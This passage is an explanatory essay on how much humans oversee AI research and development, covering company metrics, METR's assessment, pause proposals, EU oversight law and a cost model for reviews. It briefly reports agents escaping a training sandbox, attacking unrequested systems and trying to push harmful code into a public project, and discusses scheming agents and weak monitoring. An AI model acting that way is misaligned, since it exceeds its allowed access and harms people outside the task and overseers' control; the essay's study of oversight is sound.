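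Staff also correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the code works, and it may well be right, but corrections would also become rarer if people read the code less carefully. The rise in the success rate on open-ended tasks, to 76% in May, doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because a Claude judge, not a person, decided which sessions had succeeded. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", which resembles the out-of-the-loop problem.

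People at Anthropic still have an advantage in deciding what to work on and which results to trust. To see whether Claude is catching up, the company tested how well it chooses the next step in research:

1. Anthropic collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
2. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. There were 129 such moments.
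3. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step.
4. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

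The 64% does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than the staff, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. The sample leaves out the moments when the researcher chose well and Claude might have gone wrong, and Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. The test is more useful for comparing one Claude model with another, since they faced the same situations.

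### METR's independent assessment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to examine Anthropic more closely than readers of these reports can. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment ran inside the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

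METR measured the speed of progress, not human involvement. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

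METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, a pace that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without it. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. According to Globaia, METR found that AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

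This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, if it mostly leads the less important tasks. It also shows why a share of tasks can be misleading by itself. People can keep the most important decisions and still have less time for each, if results arrive twice as fast and the number of decision-makers doesn't grow as quickly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which findings depended on redacted material, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, where a reader would expect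 to learn whether human review was holding progress back.

METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

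In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's survey of how employees used its models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. The same caution applies to the March 2026 poll in *When AI builds itself*, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

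### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

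*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by dividing the agents' total running time by eight hours, and it counts people in research support roles as researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

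OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 is lower than Anthropic's 19 to 1 for research, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's researchers are more involved. The two companies define their research staff differently and may not count running time in the same way. The lower ratio could also mean that OpenAI's agents finish faster. Neither ratio measures how much of the work a person checked.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This figure covers the whole company, not just its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It also isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because a company can count generated code before or after engineers edit and merge it.

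### What the measurements leave out

Chan and colleagues argue that the important measure is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it receives. Automation can shrink this gap if it gives researchers more time to check work or better monitoring tools, but it can also widen it by producing more work to review or by leaving people without the hands-on knowledge to find errors.

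Chan and colleagues propose metrics for both sides of the gap. Companies have begun to report some of the easier ones, such as how they divide staff time and computing power. They also suggest tracking how often AI is used in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems undermine the people in charge. The most laborious metric requires reviewing past work to measure how well oversight performed. Anthropic's test of its code reviewer on old bugs is a small example, but it covers only one kind of work and only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

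The companies' figures also don't separate decisions people make themselves from recommendations they confirm. OpenAI's researchers judge which results to pursue, but if agents produce and summarise those results, it would help to know how often the researchers depart from the agents' recommendations. If they almost never do, the agents' advice could be excellent, or nobody may really be evaluating it. Planting some bad recommendations and checking whether the researchers reject them could help to show which is true.

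These figures also don't measure whether a person could have reversed a decision. Suppose an agent removes a set of documents from a model's training data because it considers them low quality. An engineer who notices before training begins can restore them in minutes. Three weeks into training, restoring them may mean starting again at great expense. If the finished model has already helped to produce data for its successor, the engineer may be unable to identify everything that needs undoing. In all three cases, the task has the same level on the automation scale, the agent has worked the same number of hours, and no monitor has blocked anything.

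Manheim and Homewood's rough measure of oversight multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. The published figures are mostly about coverage, but a company could estimate detection and remediation by sampling a few hundred decisions each quarter and recording who made each one, when a person first understood it, and how hard it would have been to undo at that point.

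## Whether human involvement will grow or shrink

Some people expect human involvement in AI work to shrink and others expect it to grow, partly because they count different things. "Involvement" can mean at least four:

- **Share of actions:** the fraction of all steps that a person takes or approves.
- **Hours worked:** the time people spend on the work, including directing and checking agents.
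- **Authority to decide:** whose choice settles the matter when a person and an AI system disagree.
- **Ability to reverse:** whether a person who finds a mistake can still undo it, and at what cost.

Different measures of human involvement can move in different directions. Suppose an engineer at an online shop used to make every change by hand in a 40-hour week. Now an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, software decides on 900 of them, and the engineer reviews the other 100. The engineer's share of actions has fallen from 100% to 10%, but the engineer still works 40 hours. The engineer's authority hasn't changed if they still decide what goes live. Changes may be easier to reverse if the shop now keeps nightly copies, or harder if the agent builds on its earlier changes before anyone reviews them.

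Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from defence to banking and concluded that a single scale hides too much. They rate the authority an organisation gives its agents separately from how people oversee them, and a higher rating isn't automatically better. They hypothesise that problems come from a mismatch between the two, with light oversight of wide authority being dangerous and heavy oversight of narrow authority wasting people's time, but they leave this for others to test.

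### A firm with one signature a week

A firm that once employed 50 people might now run on AI agents, with only a director left. The agents would take a million actions a week, such as buying stock, setting prices, answering customers and signing small contracts. Every Friday an AI system would write a two-page summary of the week, and the agents would stop working unless the director signed it.

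The director takes one in a million of the firm's actions, and human hours have fallen from 2,000 a week to perhaps one. But the director still has full formal authority, and the firm could truthfully tell its customers that a person approves all its work. The director can reverse little of that work, because by Friday the goods have shipped and the contracts are binding.

The director's authority is also weaker than it looks, because the director knows only what the summary contains, and refusing to sign would close the business, since nobody is left who could run it by hand. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a smaller version of this problem in policing. A supervisor may rely on an AI summary of an incident report to decide whether somebody is in danger, even though the summary seems like a minor convenience.

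Now suppose the summary becomes a plan that the director reads on Monday, large payments are held for five days before they leave the bank, and an outside accountant shows the director the original records of 50 random actions each week. The director still takes almost none of the actions, and the job might take five hours instead of one. But the director can now change what the agents are about to do, stop the most expensive mistakes, and check the summary against evidence its author didn't write. AI companies mostly publish figures on actions and hours, which would barely reflect the difference between the two arrangements.

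### The case that involvement will shrink

The argument that human involvement will shrink has three premises: AI output grows faster than human attention, waiting for people costs a firm money and weakens its competitive position, and AI reviewers match people on more and more kinds of check. If all three are true, firms will remove people from one check after another.

There is good evidence that AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to review it. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Anthropic's engineers would already need more than ten work weeks to read one week of their agents' output. However, people don't have to review more results as output grows to estimate how often errors occur. With a random sample of 400 results, they can estimate a 10% error rate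 to within about 3 percentage points, whether the sample comes from 10,000 results or 10 million. The share of results that people check can therefore fall a thousandfold without making that estimate any worse. Sampling doesn't work for rare but serious errors, so to catch those a firm has to either use many more reviewers or trust software.

Relins and Birks argue that public services can't have both the savings they expect from AI and meaningful human oversight. With an older tool, such as one that produces a risk score, an officer adds knowledge the tool lacks and decides whether the score makes sense. A language model that writes the whole analysis does the officer's own job. To find an error in that analysis, the officer must already know the right one or redo the work, so the expected savings depend on relaxing oversight.

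Whether Relins and Birks are right depends on how long checking takes compared with writing. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report. If properly checking an AI draft takes 15 minutes, the police force saves 45 minutes without weakening oversight. If the check takes 55 minutes, the force saves only 5, and can save more only by checking less carefully. Their claim is convincing for work that takes a long time to check, such as a summary of a long case file, where the worst fault may be an omission. It is too strong for work that can be tested quickly and reliably.

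Competition adds to the pressure to reduce human oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got out of its training sandbox, and that the company says pausing puts it at a real competitive disadvantage. But waiting for approval sets a firm back only when work has to stop, and an agent that needs approval for one task can often start another in the meantime. Mistakes also cost money, so competition hurts firms that check too little as well, provided that customers can tell.

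The evidence that AI reviewers match people comes mostly from checks with a clear right answer. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, for example, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Checks without a clear right answer are harder to automate. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which programs that passed their automatic tests were often still unfit for use. A human reviewer can also be worth keeping even if the AI is better overall, as long as the person catches errors the AI misses.

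The argument therefore makes it very likely that people will check a falling share of AI actions, and fairly likely that they will spend fewer hours on each task. It is much less relevant to how much authority people keep, since a firm could let software check every action and still leave people to decide which products to make.

### The case that involvement will grow

The opposite argument is that the same drop in the effort needed to carry out tasks will increase human involvement. People will be able to try more things, so they will have more goals to choose and more results to judge, and both are hard to automate. People will also insist that a person be accountable for what happens.

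Anthropic's experience supports the claim about demand. Its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Claude has also done work that, according to Anthropic, nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years.

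But managers don't get more time as the number of choices grows. A research manager who has ten hours a week to choose among five proposals can spend two hours on each. With 50 proposals, that falls to 12 minutes. The company can hire more managers, or it can have an AI system cut the 50 proposals to five, in which case the system has made most of the choice.

The evidence is mixed on whether judgement is hard to automate. Claude's 64% success rate in Anthropic's test of research decisions was measured at moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold generally, researchers still have a comfortable lead, because Claude would beat a researcher more than half the time only if the researcher was going wrong in over two thirds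 of cases.

Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt that this lead will protect people's role. First, models once failed at other skills that seemed to need human intuition, such as explaining why a joke is funny, but later learned them. Second, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes less taste than coming up with a new idea. Models already do very well when given a fixed goal. When asked to make a small training program run faster, Claude achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

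Choosing goals can mean predicting which experiment will work or deciding what a firm or community should want. Experiments eventually show which predictions were right, so developers can train models on the results, and there is no obvious reason why people should stay better than AI at making these predictions. Decisions about what a firm or community should want can only be checked against people's own judgement. An AI system might predict that judgement accurately, and people might let it choose for them, but they would then be giving up their authority to decide rather than being outperformed.

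Demand for accountability will increase the hours people spend on oversight only if the person who signs off can find out what happened and has enough to lose to make the effort. Patients, courts and shareholders want a person they can question and, if necessary, punish, and some laws already require human oversight. But a signature may be enough to satisfy the demand for accountability. The director in the thought experiment, for example, is accountable for everything despite understanding very little of it.

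### How both arguments can be right

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI then takes on 90% of the work and does it 100 times faster. The AI's share takes 0.9 days instead of 90, and people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Human work now takes up about 92% of the elapsed time, even though people do only a tenth of the work.

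What happens to human hours depends on how many projects there are. If the firm has only one, people work 10 days instead of 100. If it has as many as it can handle, the result looks quite different:

| Over 100 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Projects finished | 1 | 9.2 |
| Days of human work | 100 | 92 |
| Share of the work that people do | 100% | 10% |

Human involvement in this firm has nearly disappeared as a share of the work, but people still work almost as many hours as before, and every project has to wait for them.

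The same formula shows why this may not last. If the agents became ten times faster again, the project would take 10.1 days instead of 10.9, which is hardly worth paying for. If the firm instead gave half of the remaining human work to the agents, the project would take just under 6 days. Human judgement is valuable because it is the bottleneck, but that also makes it the most profitable thing to automate. The argument that human involvement will grow depends on the last tenth of the work being something that AI can't do or that someone refuses to give up.

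In the example, the steps happen one after another. If people review one project while agents work on the next, 92% is too high an estimate of how much they hold up the work.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation and describes three futures. In the first, today's tools spread but progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge results, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off. It thinks the evidence points towards the second future, in which people still set directions.

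Anthropic expects that under recursive self-improvement, people will put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying the work of an AI-run laboratory, and that the pace will depend entirely on computing power and better algorithms. Both can be true only if the laboratory hardly ever waits for a person. People could then supervise the work without approving each step (on the loop but not in it). According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years.

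### Losing influence without deciding to give it up

A firm usually knows when it removes a human check, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people as a whole could lose influence over society without anyone deciding that they should, and without any AI system trying to take power.

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If an institution ignores the people it depends on, they will eventually strike, emigrate or stop cooperating. If AI does the work instead, institutions depend less on people, even if people keep all their formal rights.

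Replacing people with AI can be sensible in each individual case. For example, a tax office that automates its audits may well serve the public better. The danger comes from the combined effect of many replacements, and from the way people's loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Owners of an economy that needs few workers can spend their wealth on influencing politics, and a government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

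This undermines the hope that people will insist on answering for outcomes, because insisting works only when somebody needs to listen to them. A country could resemble the firm with one signature a week, with elections in place of the signature.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is open to doubt because people can see many of these changes coming and vote for limits, taxes or a share of the profits while their votes still count. People may also own the AI systems, or use their own systems to negotiate, read legislation and organise on their behalf. Whether that would be enough depends on how evenly people share access to the best systems. The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how far it has gone, so it is better evidence that people can keep formal authority while losing real control than that they will.

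### Proposals to slow down

If competition pushes people out of overseeing AI, an agreement among developers to slow down together could keep people involved. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when one model fails.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work with today's models could greatly reduce those risks. His plan has three steps,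 none of which involves halting training: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. It includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement: a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei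 calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could be extended.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short and wants development to stop. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can continue capabilities research with its older models while it waits.

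Another way to judge the length of the wait is by what people can do in that time. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took eleven weeks. The study covered the whole company rather than a single model, but its duration suggests that outsiders could do serious work during the wait Amodei wants in law, and much less during the one Anthropic has adopted.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, focuses more on the size of the gap between AI and people than on the speed of progress. It proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI would base the first threshold on how well people can still monitor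 the models.

Limiting the gap matters because good intentions in the AI may not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The same argument counts against replacing human oversight as soon as AI overseers prove reliable. Reliable overseers might produce good outcomes, but people would no longer be making the decisions.

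As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that it amounts to no limits at all. That criticism is fair until someone specifies a numerical limit. Still, if an outside body enforced the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, developers would have to prove that a step is safe before taking it, which would be a real change.

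Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow down. A leader loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down at once. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators and laws, which partly answers the objection, but so far the companies have chosen the length of every pause themselves.

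Anthropic says a credible pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Much of this is still missing. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

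A shared slowdown would weaken one premise of the argument that human involvement will shrink, because a firm does not fall behind its rivals by waiting if they have to wait too. But it would not by itself put people back into the work, since a developer could spend the 14 or 90 days having one set of agents check another.

### When to hand over to AI

Some researchers think people should eventually hand much of this work to AI, and have tried to work out when that would be safe. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, argues that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves. As in Leike's plan for alignment research, people would leave the later problems to AI, but they would first have to build agents roughly as capable as human experts and establish that these agents are trustworthy.

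People should hand over the work when the agents would manage the remaining risks at least as well as people would, even if imperfectly. The agents would need to be at least as good at the work as people and at least as committed to doing it properly, and to stay that way when they work for long periods with nobody correcting them.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research considers how people could come to trust the AI agents doing that research. They can evaluate the output, by reading the research and judging whether it is sound, and the process that produced it, by studying how the agent behaves and what happens inside it. Carlsmith discusses three main ways this could fail: people may be unable to evaluate the work well enough, the agents may be scheming, or developers may run out of time.

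One objection is that the people who must check these conditions are the ones being replaced. If they could judge the agents' work reliably, they would have less need to hand it over. Otherwise, they may approve agents that share their mistakes, leaving errors in automated research undetected.

Clymer's proposal partly addresses this by setting the handover early. People can judge an agent at their own level much better than one far above it. They can also test it on problems whose answers they know but it doesn't. But an agent that handles 300 test cases without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. That would mean 1,000 serious failures in 100,000 decisions, and the estimate holds only if the real decisions resemble the test cases.

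Timing makes this harder. If people hand over the work too soon, the agents won't be good enough to do it, but if they wait too long, the people who once did it by hand will have lost practice or left, and the evidence about the agents will come mostly from other agents. The developer also has a financial interest in deciding that the conditions are met, which is a good reason to give that decision to someone else, such as the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

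People don't have to hand over all four kinds of involvement at once. They could give up most of the actions first and then most of the hours, while keeping the authority to decide and the ability to reverse. They would learn how the agents perform while mistakes are still easy to correct. This works only if somebody could take the work back, which the director with one signature a week could not. A firm that wants to keep that option has to keep paying people to practise work that its agents already do faster.

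## Which decisions people should keep, in law and in practice

If people can't check everything, someone has to choose which decisions people keep, and the law already settles part of that question. In the European Union, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to have software alone make some decisions about them.

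### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, medicine and critical areas of education among the fields concerned. The coding agent at the online shop would probably not count as high-risk, but software that assesses whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments might.

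The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
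- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a human in the loop for every decision. It may be enough to have a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

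The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two can come from different organisations, and one can be the person operating the system, according to the recital that explains the rule (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

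The checks must be separate because a second person who simply agrees with the first catches no additional errors. The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

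### Article 22 of the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a loan refusal does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

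The word "solely" matters because a firm could try to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities rule this out by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review be more than a token gesture. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap when it held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

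Under Article 14, a person oversees the system while it runs, whereas under Article 22 a person often reviews a decision only after it is made, and only if somebody objects. Reviewing only contested decisions takes far fewer working hours, but it misses mistakes that the people affected don't notice or don't contest.

### The criticism that people can't do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot perform the required oversight, partly because of automation bias. It argues that the policies therefore give governments a justification for using flawed algorithms, because a human reviewer makes the algorithms appear safe. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and that the proposed human oversight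 works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm.

A second criticism is that human operators take the blame for failures they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

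A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can work and why it can be hard to judge. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had failed to watch the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

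The AI Act could produce similar cases. It requires developers to supply instructions for human oversight, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed them. An overseer who had ten seconds for each case could fail to follow them closely through no fault of their own. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

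*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, keep things running when the machine fails, treat someone with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. Each job needs a different design. Someone who corrects errors needs time and evidence, whereas someone who hears an appeal needs the power to change the outcome. A law that requires only "a human" may result in a person equipped for none of these jobs.

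### The case for a named person

The main defence of these rules is that somebody has to answer for what happened. A court can't usefully question a language model under oath, and when a developer, a supplier and a user have each contributed to a mistake, each can blame the others. If a firm has to name the person in charge, that person has a reason to ask for better records, more time or a working stop button before anything goes wrong.

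McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is, and that current systems penalise whoever overrides them. The first complaint is only partly fair. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it is reasonable to let a hospital and a bank choose differently. The second complaint is more serious, because an employee who has to explain every override to a manager, but not approvals, will approve more.

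A rule that requires a person to do a task doesn't guarantee that the person will do it. McClune also mentions a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

Both sides could accept a rule that separates accountability for a system from liability for its failures. A named person would have to explain what happened and have the power to stop the system, while the firm would remain liable unless it could show that this person had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Without that condition, the named person could easily take the blame for the firm.

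Evidence could replace some of this argument. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways to check whether a firm complies, ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but only a trial, such as one with planted errors, can show whether overseers press it when they should. Green's objection applies most strongly to checklists, which regulators may prefer because they are so much cheaper.

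### Microsoft's draft code

Laws apply to the organisations that build and use AI, but a developer can also try to train its models to leave room for human decisions. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", as Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports.

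Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the shop's agent needed the live customer database to finish a repair but didn't have access, it would have to stop and report that it had failed, even if it could find another way in.

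This ranking leaves some of the user's work unfinished, but a person's refusal would be final. It doesn't help anyone notice when to refuse, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how reliably its models would follow it.

### Four criteria for dividing the work

Neither the law nor a code of conduct specifies which of the agent's 1,000 weekly requests the shop's engineer should read. Four criteria can help the shop choose: whether anyone can undo the action, how much is at stake, whether a test can show that the action succeeded, and whether the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

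A simple calculation connects them. Reviewing an action is worth the cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it if so, *L* is the loss that nobody could undo afterwards, and *c* is the cost of the review. High stakes raise *L*, and reversibility lowers it. A good automatic test lowers *p*, because it stops bad actions before they reach the reviewer. Independent evidence raises *d*.

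At the shop, one request in 1,000 is bad and the classifier misses 11% of those, so *p* is 0.00011 for a request that the classifier has allowed. If the engineer's time costs €60 an hour, an 18-second glance costs €0.30. A glance that catches 5% of the remaining bad requests is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about €55,000. A one-minute review costs €1. If the engineer also sees a report of what the command changed in an isolated copy, and so catches 90%, the review is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about €10,000. The longer review is worth doing in more cases because the engineer has much better evidence.

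The result is an average, so it is a poor guide when a single mistake could close the business. It also leaves out decisions that people keep for reasons other than accuracy, such as what the shop sells or how it treats a customer who can't pay. The table applies the criteria to five decisions.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Can a test check it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change code in a test copy | Yes, in seconds | Mostly | The agent |
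| Refund a disputed €15 order | Mostly | No | An AI system, with random audits |
| Put new payment code live | The code, yes; wrong charges need refunds | Partly | The engineer, who sees the changed lines and test results |
| Delete old customer records | Only from a backup | Not in time | The engineer, after making a backup |
| Choose who may pay in instalments | Partly | No | Managers set the rule, and a person hears objections |

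### A reviewer who refused

An incident in July 2026 shows the value of a reviewer with independent evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a computer security challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent went beyond its task and tried to get harmful code into a public software project run by people unconnected to the test. A human maintainer of the project refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

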